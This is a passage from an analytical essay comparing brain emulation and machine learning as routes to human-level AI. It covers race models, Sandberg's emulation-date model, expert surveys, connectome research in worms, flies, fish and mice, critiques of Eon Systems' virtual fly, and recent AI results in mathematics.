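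In the race model, Koene's scenario means that machine learning's hazard falls over time. Suppose it is 20% a year for ten years and 0.5% after that, while emulation's stays at 2%. Emulation begins with a 17% chance of being first, but if neither route has arrived after ten years, its chance rises to 80%. Everyone knows these hazards from the start, and the stall happens because the fast period ends. In the table's stall, by contrast, people gradually learn over the ten years that machine learning was hard all along.

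Emulation research can be worth doing as a hedge against machine learning stalling, even if a stall is unlikely. The research takes a long time, so people who wait for a stall before they start will have lost years. That part of Koene's argument seems sound, but he gives no probability for a stall, and the right amount of emulation research depends on that probability.

His argument supports emulation *research* much better than it supports the priority claim. Koene wants researchers to discover how different parts of the brain use their algorithms together, by emulating circuits from scans of particular pieces of tissue and following a single thought process from beginning to end. AI developers could use those discoveries without copying anyone's brain (the spillover problem again). If brain-inspired AI is a third competitor with its own hazard $b$, emulation's chance is

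$$\frac{e}{e+m+b}$$

Adding a 2% hazard for brain-inspired AI to the post-stall hazards of 2% for emulation and 0.5% for machine learning lowers emulation's chance of arriving first from 80% to 44%. If the hedge succeeded by producing brain-inspired AI, it would still have been a good investment, but emulation would not have arrived first.

Koene expected to know within a few years whether the stall was coming. So far, forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues warn that all the methods have serious limitations, but forecasters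 who expected a stall would presumably have moved their dates later.

### When the two dates depend on each other

The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the race model. It also appears in The Uncertain Future, an early web tool for forecasting AI that *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced. Users enter a probability distribution for each part of the problem, such as how long Moore's law will last, and the tool calculates the resulting dates for AI. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted people to stop relying on one vivid story about the future, because even experts put too much confidence in scenarios that are easy to picture. Two users who disagree about AI can also use the tool to find out which part of the problem they disagree on.

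The tool divides human-level AI into "neuromorphic" and "non-neuromorphic". The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* define "neuromorphic" AI as a software model that copies the brain in enough detail to reproduce general intelligence, without the programmers having to understand it. This is very close to emulation, whereas elsewhere "neuromorphic" usually means brain-inspired.

According to *A5 Math*, one of the tool's help pages, the chance of having a copied brain by a given year is the product of three probabilities:

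- that AI is possible in principle,
- that the best-funded project can afford enough computing power by then,
- that scientists know enough about the brain by then.

Users enter their distribution for the other route directly. *A6 Math* then combines the two, writing $E$ for a copied brain by that year and $M$ for other human-level AI by that year:

$$P(E \text{ or } M) = P(E) + P(M) - P(E)\,P(M)$$

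The last term is correct only if the two arrivals are independent. If they are, someone who gives brain emulation a 30% chance by 2050 and other AI a 50% chance gets a 65% chance that at least one arrives by then.

This total doesn't show which route came first, but the same inputs give a range. There is a 15% chance that only the copied brain has arrived by 2050 and a 15% chance that both have. The chance that a copied brain arrives by 2050 and comes first is therefore between 15% and 30%.

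The tool's makers admit that people's uncertainties about its inputs are not independent. The technologies might all advance faster than a user expects, or all more slowly, because of the general rate of progress in society or the user's optimism. How much this matters depends on the kind of dependence.

If something speeds up both routes equally, the dates change but the odds don't. Multiplying both hazards by $k$ gives

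$$\frac{ke}{ke+km} = \frac{e}{e+m}$$

The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* explains that smarter researchers bring AI of either type closer "as though time were running faster". In the tool, then, enhancing human intelligence speeds up both routes equally and doesn't change which arrives first.

A shared obstacle would hurt emulation's chances much more, because a stall in machine learning would then suggest that emulation is hard too. In the earlier example, emulation's hazard was 2% whether machine learning was easy or hard. But whatever makes intelligence hard to train might also make it hard to copy. Suppose emulation's hazard is 2% if machine learning is easy but only 0.2% if it is hard. Emulation then starts with a 19% chance of being first, and ten years without either route arriving raise this to only 27%, compared with 71% in the earlier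 example. The argument that a stall in AI favours emulation therefore needs a reason to think that emulation wouldn't stall as well.

Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* thought AI could speed up the arrival of emulation. If AI tools raised emulation's hazard from 1% to 5% while machine learning's stayed at 10%, emulation's chance of arriving first would rise from 9% to 33%. But AI that can speed up neuroscience can probably speed up AI research too. If machine learning's hazard also doubled to 20%, emulation's chance would be 20%. And if the help came mostly from AI that had already reached human level, it would come too late to change which route arrived first.

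Participants raised the possibility that emulation could come before AGI only if countries coordinated a moratorium on building AGI by machine learning. A moratorium would directly lower the chance of machine learning reaching human level in any given year, but it might also lower emulation's chance if it stopped laboratories from developing the AI tools they use to analyse brain scans.

### Sandberg's model of the emulation date

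To use the race model, a forecaster needs a distribution for when emulation might arrive. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, produced one by generating 100,000 random scenarios. In each scenario, a computer program drew values for the main unknowns and worked out the earliest date at which someone could emulate a human brain:

1. **Detail.** The program picks how fine the emulation must be, centred on detailed models of the electrical activity of neurons. This sets the computing power required.
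2. **Budget.** A project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. **Hardware.** The program fits an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data on computing power. Growth therefore slows down eventually, at a different level in each scenario.
4. **Scanning.** Serious research begins at some point within thirty years and typically needs about another ten to produce a suitable scanner.
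5. **Neuroscience.** Turning scans into a working model starts at the same time, but Sandberg makes its duration much more uncertain.

Emulation arrives when the last requirement is ready:

$$T_E = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\, T_{\text{scanning}},\, T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of the arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Mandelbaum reported this as a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, which is true only if emulation eventually arrives. In 20% of Sandberg's scenarios it never does, because computers never become powerful enough. Counting those scenarios, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s.

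Leaving out the condition would be even more misleading for an earlier version of the model, which used different computing data. Its median date was 2059, which looks more optimistic, but emulation never arrived in 51% of its scenarios. The overall chance of emulation by 2059 was therefore only about 25%, and it stayed below 50% for every later date.

Sandberg writes that the model behind these figures largely combines his own guesses, but does so openly so that others can substitute theirs. The time needed for neuroscience is one of these guesses, and the model assumes that scientists can eventually turn a scan into a working brain model. It also leaves out other AI entirely, so it can't estimate the chance that emulation comes first.

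But it can limit that chance. Emulation can be first only if it arrives before 2040 or if machine learning hasn't reached human level by 2040. This is true whether or not the two dates are independent, so

$$P(\text{emulation first}) \le P(T_E < 2040) + P(T_M \ge 2040)$$

Assuming emulation ever arrives, Sandberg's model gives it a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, or about 2% without that assumption. Someone who accepts this and is certain that machine learning will reach human level before 2040 can give emulation at most a 2% chance of winning. Someone who is only 90% certain can give it up to 12%, and 10 points of that come from the chance that machine learning takes longer.

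In the model, the first emulation might also be too expensive to compete for jobs. Sandberg estimates that an emulation becomes roughly competitive with human workers when its computing costs about $1 million. In the 56% of scenarios where hardware is the last requirement to be ready, the first emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion. If neuroscience comes last instead, computers may by then be so cheap that a laboratory could run thousands or even billions of emulations as soon as it had one.

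### Which evidence separates the routes

Evidence should change someone's estimate of the winner only if it is more likely under one outcome than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{emulation first})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{machine learning first})}$$

Multiplying the old odds on emulation by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a laboratory emulates a worm that learns as live worms do. Someone might think there was a 60% chance of seeing this by 2030 if emulation is going to win and a 20% chance if machine learning is. The ratio is then 3. If that person had given emulation a 9% chance, they should raise it to 23%. Someone who started at 1% should go up only to about 3%, and would need much stronger evidence to make emulation the favourite.

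Here is how some possible evidence would affect emulation's odds of coming first:

| Evidence | Effect on emulation's odds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A worm emulation that learns | Raises them | It tests scans and cell models and does little for language models |
| A long plateau in AI, despite larger training runs | Raises them | Machine learning looks harder |
| AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks | Lowers them | Machine learning looks closer |
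| Cheaper computing | Little change | Both routes use it |
| A discovery about how the cortex learns | Unclear | It could help brain-inspired AI more than emulation |

The software milestone comes from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest that people agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. They say forecasts of a long wait for AGI would need revising if AI completed such projects by itself or substantially automated more than half of AI research. Automating that much research would also suggest that machine learning's hazard was rising, because AI would be speeding up its own development.

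Cheaper computing probably favours machine learning slightly, unless something other than computing is holding AI back. In Sandberg's model, neuroscience is the last requirement to be ready in 35% of scenarios and scanning in 8%. Cheaper computing wouldn't bring emulation forward in those scenarios, whereas AI developers can use it straight away.

The bottleneck also affects how people should interpret a lack of progress. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers should have working emulations of small animals long before they can run a human one, so a lack of animal emulations is strong evidence that human emulation isn't close. If neuroscience is the obstacle, Sandberg thinks success could come suddenly, long after most people have written the field off. In that case, a decade without visible progress would be much weaker evidence that human emulation is far away.

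People should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If AI stops improving and investors then leave, they probably leave mostly because it stopped improving. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each event would overstate the evidence that machine learning is hard.

### What the expert surveys measured

Several surveys have asked experts about emulation and other routes, but their questions differ in important ways. The question closest to the priority claim is in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). The survey asked attendees of an Oxford conference on machine intelligence how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 chose emulation, 12 chose a machine substantially inspired by biology and 12 chose a completely artificial one.

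Respondents had to circle the single most likely option, so this result doesn't mean they gave emulation a 25% chance. If everyone had given emulation a 30% chance and the other two options 35% each, nobody would have circled emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also found that the answers were statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split, and they warned that the group was small and self-selected. The survey does show that emulation was a respectable guess among people interested in the subject in 2011.

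They also asked for any milestone that would make people expect human-level AI within five years. Eight answers mentioned emulation, mostly of a mammal such as a mouse, dog or monkey, and nobody mentioned a worm. Some answers named AI achievements, including a human-level AI researcher and AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the respondents, 29% chose emulation, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks. People could choose several approaches, so someone who chose emulation might have expected it to provide useful ideas without reaching human level first.

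Among respondents who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, 46% chose emulation, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors did. A survey's result on this subject therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. The most-cited authors knew more about conventional AI, but comparing the two routes also requires knowledge of brain scanning, which they didn't necessarily have.

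The most recent survey is *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad questioned 67 experts in early 2025. The participants divided 100% between possible answers to the question of what the first digital mind would be. The median answers were 50% for a machine learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for no digital mind ever. (Medians need not add up to 100%.)

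But a "digital mind" here is a computer system capable of subjective experience, with roughly a human's capacity to be well or badly off. Participants were therefore forecasting consciousness rather than human-level intellectual ability. They gave a median probability of 88% that a brain simulation could, in principle, have subjective experience, and 70% that a machine learning system could. Some of the 15% therefore probably reflects doubt that trained systems can ever be conscious. Someone could be certain that machine learning will reach human level first and still think that the first conscious machine will be an emulation built decades later.

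## What brain research shows about how close emulation is

Brain research gives more direct evidence about emulation than expert surveys, which collect opinions. A result bears on the feasibility claim if it helps show whether a copied nervous system can work, and on the priority claim if it changes how soon human emulation is likely compared with human-level machine learning. Work on worms, flies and fish mostly concerns feasibility. In mice and humans, researchers have mapped only tiny pieces of tissue, so the evidence there mostly concerns how long emulation would take.

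Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who reviewed five species in 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several times over | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking unfinished | About 80%, slowly |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, male and female | Tens of thousands |
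| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

### The worm

Biologists published the connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, after fifteen years of work. They combined slices from five animals, including a larva and a male, so their map did not describe any individual worm. That matters because up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ even between two worms of the same age and sex.

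BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most complete worm models so far. It links a model of the nervous system to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The neurons drive the muscles, the body moves through a simulated fluid, and its new surroundings change the input to the sensory neurons. The virtual worm follows a chemical trail in a zigzag like a live worm's.

The model includes only 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total. Zhao and colleagues checked five of these against electrical recordings from real cells and set the rest by functional group. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so a program adjusted them until the correlations between neurons resembled those in live worms. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right synapses. The simulated worm also moved forward badly when its synapses were deleted, which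 shows that the model needs connections but not that they must match a real worm's.

BAAIWorm reproduces no other behaviour. A live worm also learns to approach smells it associates with food and avoid those it associates with harm. It sleeps, and it searches in widening circuits when food disappears. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes any of the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules.

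A 2023 study by Randi and colleagues shows that these omissions matter. They activated worm neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. This supports Mandelbaum's argument that wiring is not enough. But it also supports the feasibility claim a little, since it shows that researchers can measure some of what a wiring map leaves out.

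One could also ignore the wiring and train a network on recordings alone. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for roughly 20–30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the data cut the best-scaling model's error by a factor of 1.57. To get from 20 steps to 180, which is a little over two minutes, they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms. The estimate seems to assume that the error must fall ninefold, which multiplies the data required by

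$$2^{\ln 9/\ln 1.57} \approx 29$$

If emulating an animal with 300 neurons takes that much data, nobody will emulate a human brain from recordings alone. A wiring map is valuable because it might replace most of those recordings.

None of the worm results has much bearing on priority. Most worm neurons use graded signals rather than the electrical pulses common in human brains, and even after a perfect worm emulation, almost all the work of scanning a human brain would remain.

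### The fruit fly

Flies have a far richer set of behaviours, and their wiring is now the best mapped of any animal with legs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest brain map to date, a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that Google and the Janelia research campus published in September 2026. A map of a female fly's brain appeared in 2024, and that year Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model of about 140,000 neurons with roughly 50 million synaptic connections.

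Each neuron in their model is very simple. Its voltage rises as signals arrive and leaks away between them:

$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ above its resting level, $s_j(t)$ is the train of pulses from neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The connectome determines which $w_{ij}$ are nonzero, and neuron $j$'s probable neurotransmitter determines whether that neuron's effect is positive or negative. Sceptics had worried for years about missing information of this kind. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked in 2013 what modellers would need to know besides the connections.

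When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in their simulated fly brain, activity spread to the neurons that start feeding, and the firing resembled recordings from real flies. Nobody had trained the connections to do this. The result supports the feasibility of emulation, and is probably the best evidence so far that a wiring map can yield working behaviour. But Schons points out in the 2026 Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the modellers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding. The model also can't learn, because its connection weights $w_{ij}$ never change.

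### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Futurism quoted its claim that the emulated brain's own circuits drove several behaviours.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

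1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model works out how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Real flies have over 1,000 of them.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements of a virtual body with 87 joints, and the new position changes what the fly senses.

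The wiring was responsible for only part of this:

| Part of the behaviour | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to sugar or dust | Earlier experiments on flies |
| Whether the signal reaches neurons for feeding or grooming | The wiring, with simplified cells |
| How strongly a command turns the body or speeds it up | Values that Eon chose by hand |
| The movements of the legs in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
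| Vision | A separate model, with almost no effect on behaviour |

So the wiring could help determine whether the fly ate or groomed, but it didn't generate the movements for walking. Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The 2024 model had already produced the feeding and grooming responses without a body. The demonstration therefore adds little evidence that emulation is feasible, and it didn't bring human emulation any closer.

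Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how easily such a video can mislead. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body, randomly linking 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The virtual body walked very much like a fly, though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call their creation "biologically meaningless" and argue that a randomly wired brain would have done just as well, since all the learning happened in the separate network.

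This criticism applies more to the walking of Eon's model fly than to its feeding and grooming. The sphinx received its sensory signals at random, whereas Eon used neurons that biologists had already linked to taste, touch and particular actions. Still, nobody outside the company can tell how much the fly's wiring contributed. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hasn't published enough detail to show that its model is more accurate.

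Benjamin Cowley, another neuroscientist, suggested the obvious control of scrambling the connections and running the program again. If the scrambled fly still ate and groomed at the right moments, the real wiring would have contributed nothing. Eon reports no such test in its account. Carboncopies argues that a proper check must look inside the brain model for activity patterns known from live flies, as well as at what the body does.

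Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 review with Zanichelli, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Some of Eon's advisers were unhappy too. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

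### Fish, mice and human tissue

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of the brain through a microscope. For a dataset called ZAPBench, a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli. They then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. When Schons wrote, the team expected to finish its connectome in 2026.

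Having both kinds of data from one animal allows a test that wasn't possible with the fly. Modellers can predict the fish's activity from past activity alone, then add its wiring and see whether the predictions improve. If they improve a lot, that supports the idea that a wiring map can replace recordings. If they barely improve, the map is probably missing something important. Models without the wiring have been poor at predicting far ahead, and training them on two other fish as well didn't help.

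A smaller fish study is already encouraging. Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of one larva, using its wiring and what biologists knew of the cell types. The model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish, whose wiring nobody had mapped. The model is very simple and the circuit is small, but predicting function from structure in this way supports the feasibility of emulation, at least for circuits that differ little between individuals.

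The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Researchers have built models of parts of the mouse cortex, but not of a whole mouse brain.

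The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 identified neurons, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of them by the time of the 2025 review. A simulation called the "Digital Brain" ran with 86 billion neurons, but as Schons explains, its makers at Fudan University extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, not from this map, and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one has. The simulation took about ten hours to run about five minutes of brain time, or 1/120 of natural speed.

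These mammal results are mainly relevant to priority. They suggest that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a human emulation, but that researchers have barely started collecting the data for one.

### Recording living brains

The first bottleneck is recording what neurons do. No method captures more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving every electrical pulse. That includes the worm, whose body bends so much that software loses track of the cells.

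All the methods for recording neural activity involve trade-offs. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, can cover about a million neurons in a mouse but is too slow to detect individual pulses in many of them. Electrodes are fast enough, but they typically record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons and damage tissue when inserted. A newer method that makes voltage visible has covered 25–33% of a zebrafish larva's neurons at more than 200 frames a second, but the data come from only one fish.

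Schons assumes that a full recording needs 200 measurements per neuron per second. The best optical recordings in mice take about 20 measurements a second from a million neurons. The shortfall for a whole brain is therefore

$$\frac{70\text{ million}\times 200}{1\text{ million}\times 20} = 700 \quad\text{(mouse)}, \qquad \frac{86\text{ billion}\times 200}{1\text{ million}\times 20} = 860{,}000 \quad\text{(human)}$$

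Better equipment may not make it possible to record activity throughout a human brain, because light doesn't reach most of the brain and filling it with electrodes would destroy it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does. Modellers could then infer the activity of human neurons from dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". The estimates for mice and humans depend on it, so it is probably the biggest uncertainty in the plan.

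### Mapping the wiring

Mapping has improved much faster. Researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading takes 20–30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches.

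In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated what a whole mouse connectome would require:

- **Imaging:** $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years.
- **Proofreading:** $7–21 billion.
- **Total time:** up to 17 years.

Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, for three reasons. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can image it. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. Google's tracing program, PATHFINDER, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

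The last of these would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million. The $100 million estimate for the total therefore depends on the other two methods working well at full scale, which nobody has yet shown. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems easier to defend.

For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. It was about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and is now about $100 in small animals, but in rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

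Storage is a smaller problem. A human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2–2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods reduce such data by a factor of up to 128, which would leave about 16–22 million terabytes.

Cheaper mapping matters somewhat for feasibility, because labs could compare the wiring of many animals. It matters more for priority, because it shortens a step that any human emulation needs. Machine learning is partly responsible for the lower cost, since PATHFINDER is a neural network. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much, because people still have to cut, stain and image physical tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can work.

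### The rules of learning

Modelling is the third bottleneck. Computers can already run large networks of simple neurons. The hardest part is finding out how each synapse changes with experience, and Zanichelli and colleagues say their review gives "only a glimpse" of this subject. In Shiu's fly model, the synapse strengths $w_{ij}$ are constants, but an emulation that learned would need a rule for changing them.

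Neuroscientists do know some candidate rules. One is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, and weaker if it fires just after. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the first neuron's pulse to the second's, a standard version is

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\exp(-\Delta t/\tau_+) & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\exp(\Delta t/\tau_-) & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

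Even this simple rule has four constants, which may differ between types of synapse. Chemicals such as dopamine can also change whether a synapse learns. Over longer periods, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones, which the equation leaves out.

A connectome can't supply these rules because it records the brain at a single moment, after death, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but they have to separate the effects of training from the ordinary differences between individuals, which are large even in worms. They can also watch living brains learn, but most recordings last minutes or hours, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of the chemicals involved.

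Without the learning rules, a finished model of the human brain would fall short of human-level AI. If scientists discovered the rules, emulation would look much more feasible, but it might not become more likely to come first, because of the spillover problem.

### Expert dates and costs

Schons gives the most detailed recent estimates, which he bases on conversations with experts and on trends in the technology:

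| Emulation | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | In three to eight years | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

Schons describes the mouse and human figures, which depend on succeeding with a small animal first, as optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse arriving ten years later and the human 20 to 50 years later. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, which includes Sandberg's 2014 median of 2064. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because they will combine data from many individuals. An emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories and personality, might come later.

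Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, which is more than his estimate for the whole emulation. The lower figure makes sense only if scanning becomes much cheaper over the next twenty years. That may well happen, given how quickly prices have fallen so far, but the research has not shown that it will.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published an article with similar dates. It includes an interview with Anton Arkhipov, a neuroscientist there, and gives dates of three to eight years away for full fish and fly emulations and "a few decades away" for a human one. The estimates aren't independent, because Arkhipov and Schons both worked on the 2025 review. According to the article, a human emulation would also need an "unprecedented financial commitment".

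Funding is far below that level. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes another project, led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind a fly connectome. Bock wants to use the technology across biology, so not all of that money is for emulation. Schons thinks $100 million would pay for a serious attempt at a small animal. This is little by AI companies' standards, so a single rich donor could bring the fly's date forward considerably. The human date is much harder to bring forward, because it depends on the earlier stages succeeding.

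Even if everything goes as well as Schons hopes, emulation will come first only if machine learning takes until the late 2040s to reach human level. Progress in the past few years has made emulation look more feasible, but it gives much less support to the claim that emulation will come first.

### Brain models that are not emulations

Some of the largest new brain projects do not aim to emulate a brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which began in November. The project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on the data. Private donors are funding it, and Stanford would not disclose the amount.

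In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, and describe what they remember. A scanner measures blood flow in the brain with a resolution of about a millimetre, and a wearable device measures the brain's magnetic fields with a resolution of about a millisecond. The model learns to predict this activity and the volunteers' behaviour, and the researchers test it on conditions it wasn't trained on.

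No step involves a map of anyone's synapses. A cubic millimetre of human cortex can contain around 16,000 neurons, so a scanner with millimetre resolution blurs thousands of cells together. The institute proposes that matching both kinds of recording at once will give the model a finer resolution than either has alone, perhaps as good as recordings from inside the skull. Even if that works, the model will produce the right activity in its own way. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

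The phrase "digital twin" makes it easy to confuse predictive models with emulations. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) uses it for a model that predicts how a person's brain will respond to sights and sounds, and Shiu suggested it for Eon's fly. Predictive models may be very useful in medicine and in planning experiments. But success at Stanford would be only weak evidence that emulation is feasible, and no evidence that it will come first.

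### Milestones to watch

The most informative results in the next few years will probably come from small animals. A convincing emulation would have to do more than move like the original, because the digital sphinx did that. The results below would be much harder to fake with a trained controller:

| Milestone | Claim it would support | If attempts keep failing |
|---|---|---|
| A fly's real wiring predicts behaviour much better than scrambled wiring, with the same body and controllers | Feasibility | The wiring map probably lacks something essential |
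| A worm or fly emulation learns new associations at the animal's own pace | Feasibility, and priority a little | Human emulations may be unable to learn jobs |
| A copy of a trained fly remembers its training, and a copy of an untrained fly doesn't | Feasibility | Scans may miss where the brain stores memories |
| A model infers the activity of mouse neurons from dead tissue alone | Both | Human emulation has no clear way round the recording problem |
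| A laboratory maps a whole mouse brain for $100–300 million | Mainly priority | The dates for humans move back |

Comparing two flies would be an especially good test of whether a scan captures memory. A laboratory could train one fly to avoid a smell, leave another untrained, scan both brains and build both copies by the same automatic procedure. The modellers shouldn't know which fly was trained. If the trained fly's copy avoided the smell and the other copy didn't, the scan must have captured the memory, since the modellers could not have built it into the copy by accident. The laboratory would need to repeat this with many pairs, because untrained flies also differ in what they avoid.

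A successful fly emulation could also be bad news if it needed more detail than expected. Schons mentions that accurate models might need hundreds of different molecular labels for each neuron, not just a few. If a fly emulation worked only with all of them, that would support feasibility, but it would also mean that a human emulation would be slower and more expensive.

Inferring activity from dead mouse tissue matters most for setting priorities. A fly emulation could succeed using recordings that nobody will ever be able to make in a human, and the project might then stall at the mouse. If the inference worked in mice, the remaining obstacles to human emulation would be mostly money and scale, and a forecast of the late 2040s would start to look reasonable rather than optimistic.

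## Whether machine learning has already reached human level

Even on an optimistic schedule, nobody will emulate a human brain before the late 2040s. Some researchers think machine learning has already reached human level, which would mean it got there first. Whether they are right depends on the test. As of late 2026, AI models match or beat experts at a great many clearly stated, checkable intellectual tasks. But they still run small businesses badly, and AI earns well under 1% of what human workers earn.

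### Tasks with a clear answer

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a log of AI news, lists two very different results from November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic and the company's Claude model found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with arguments formalised for a computer to check. With little prompting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra identified the creator of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes and found a new archival source.

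AI has progressed so fast in mathematics that recent judgements of it are already out of date. In a July podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin said that an OpenAI model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, but he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics by then. By September the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), no longer expected that anyone would ever need him to prove a theorem.

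The unit distance result depended more on persistence and wide knowledge than on sudden insight. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it. The model worked methodically through the possible ways to disprove it, and the one that succeeded needed a technique from a different branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had started on the same approach but gave up because it was so complicated.

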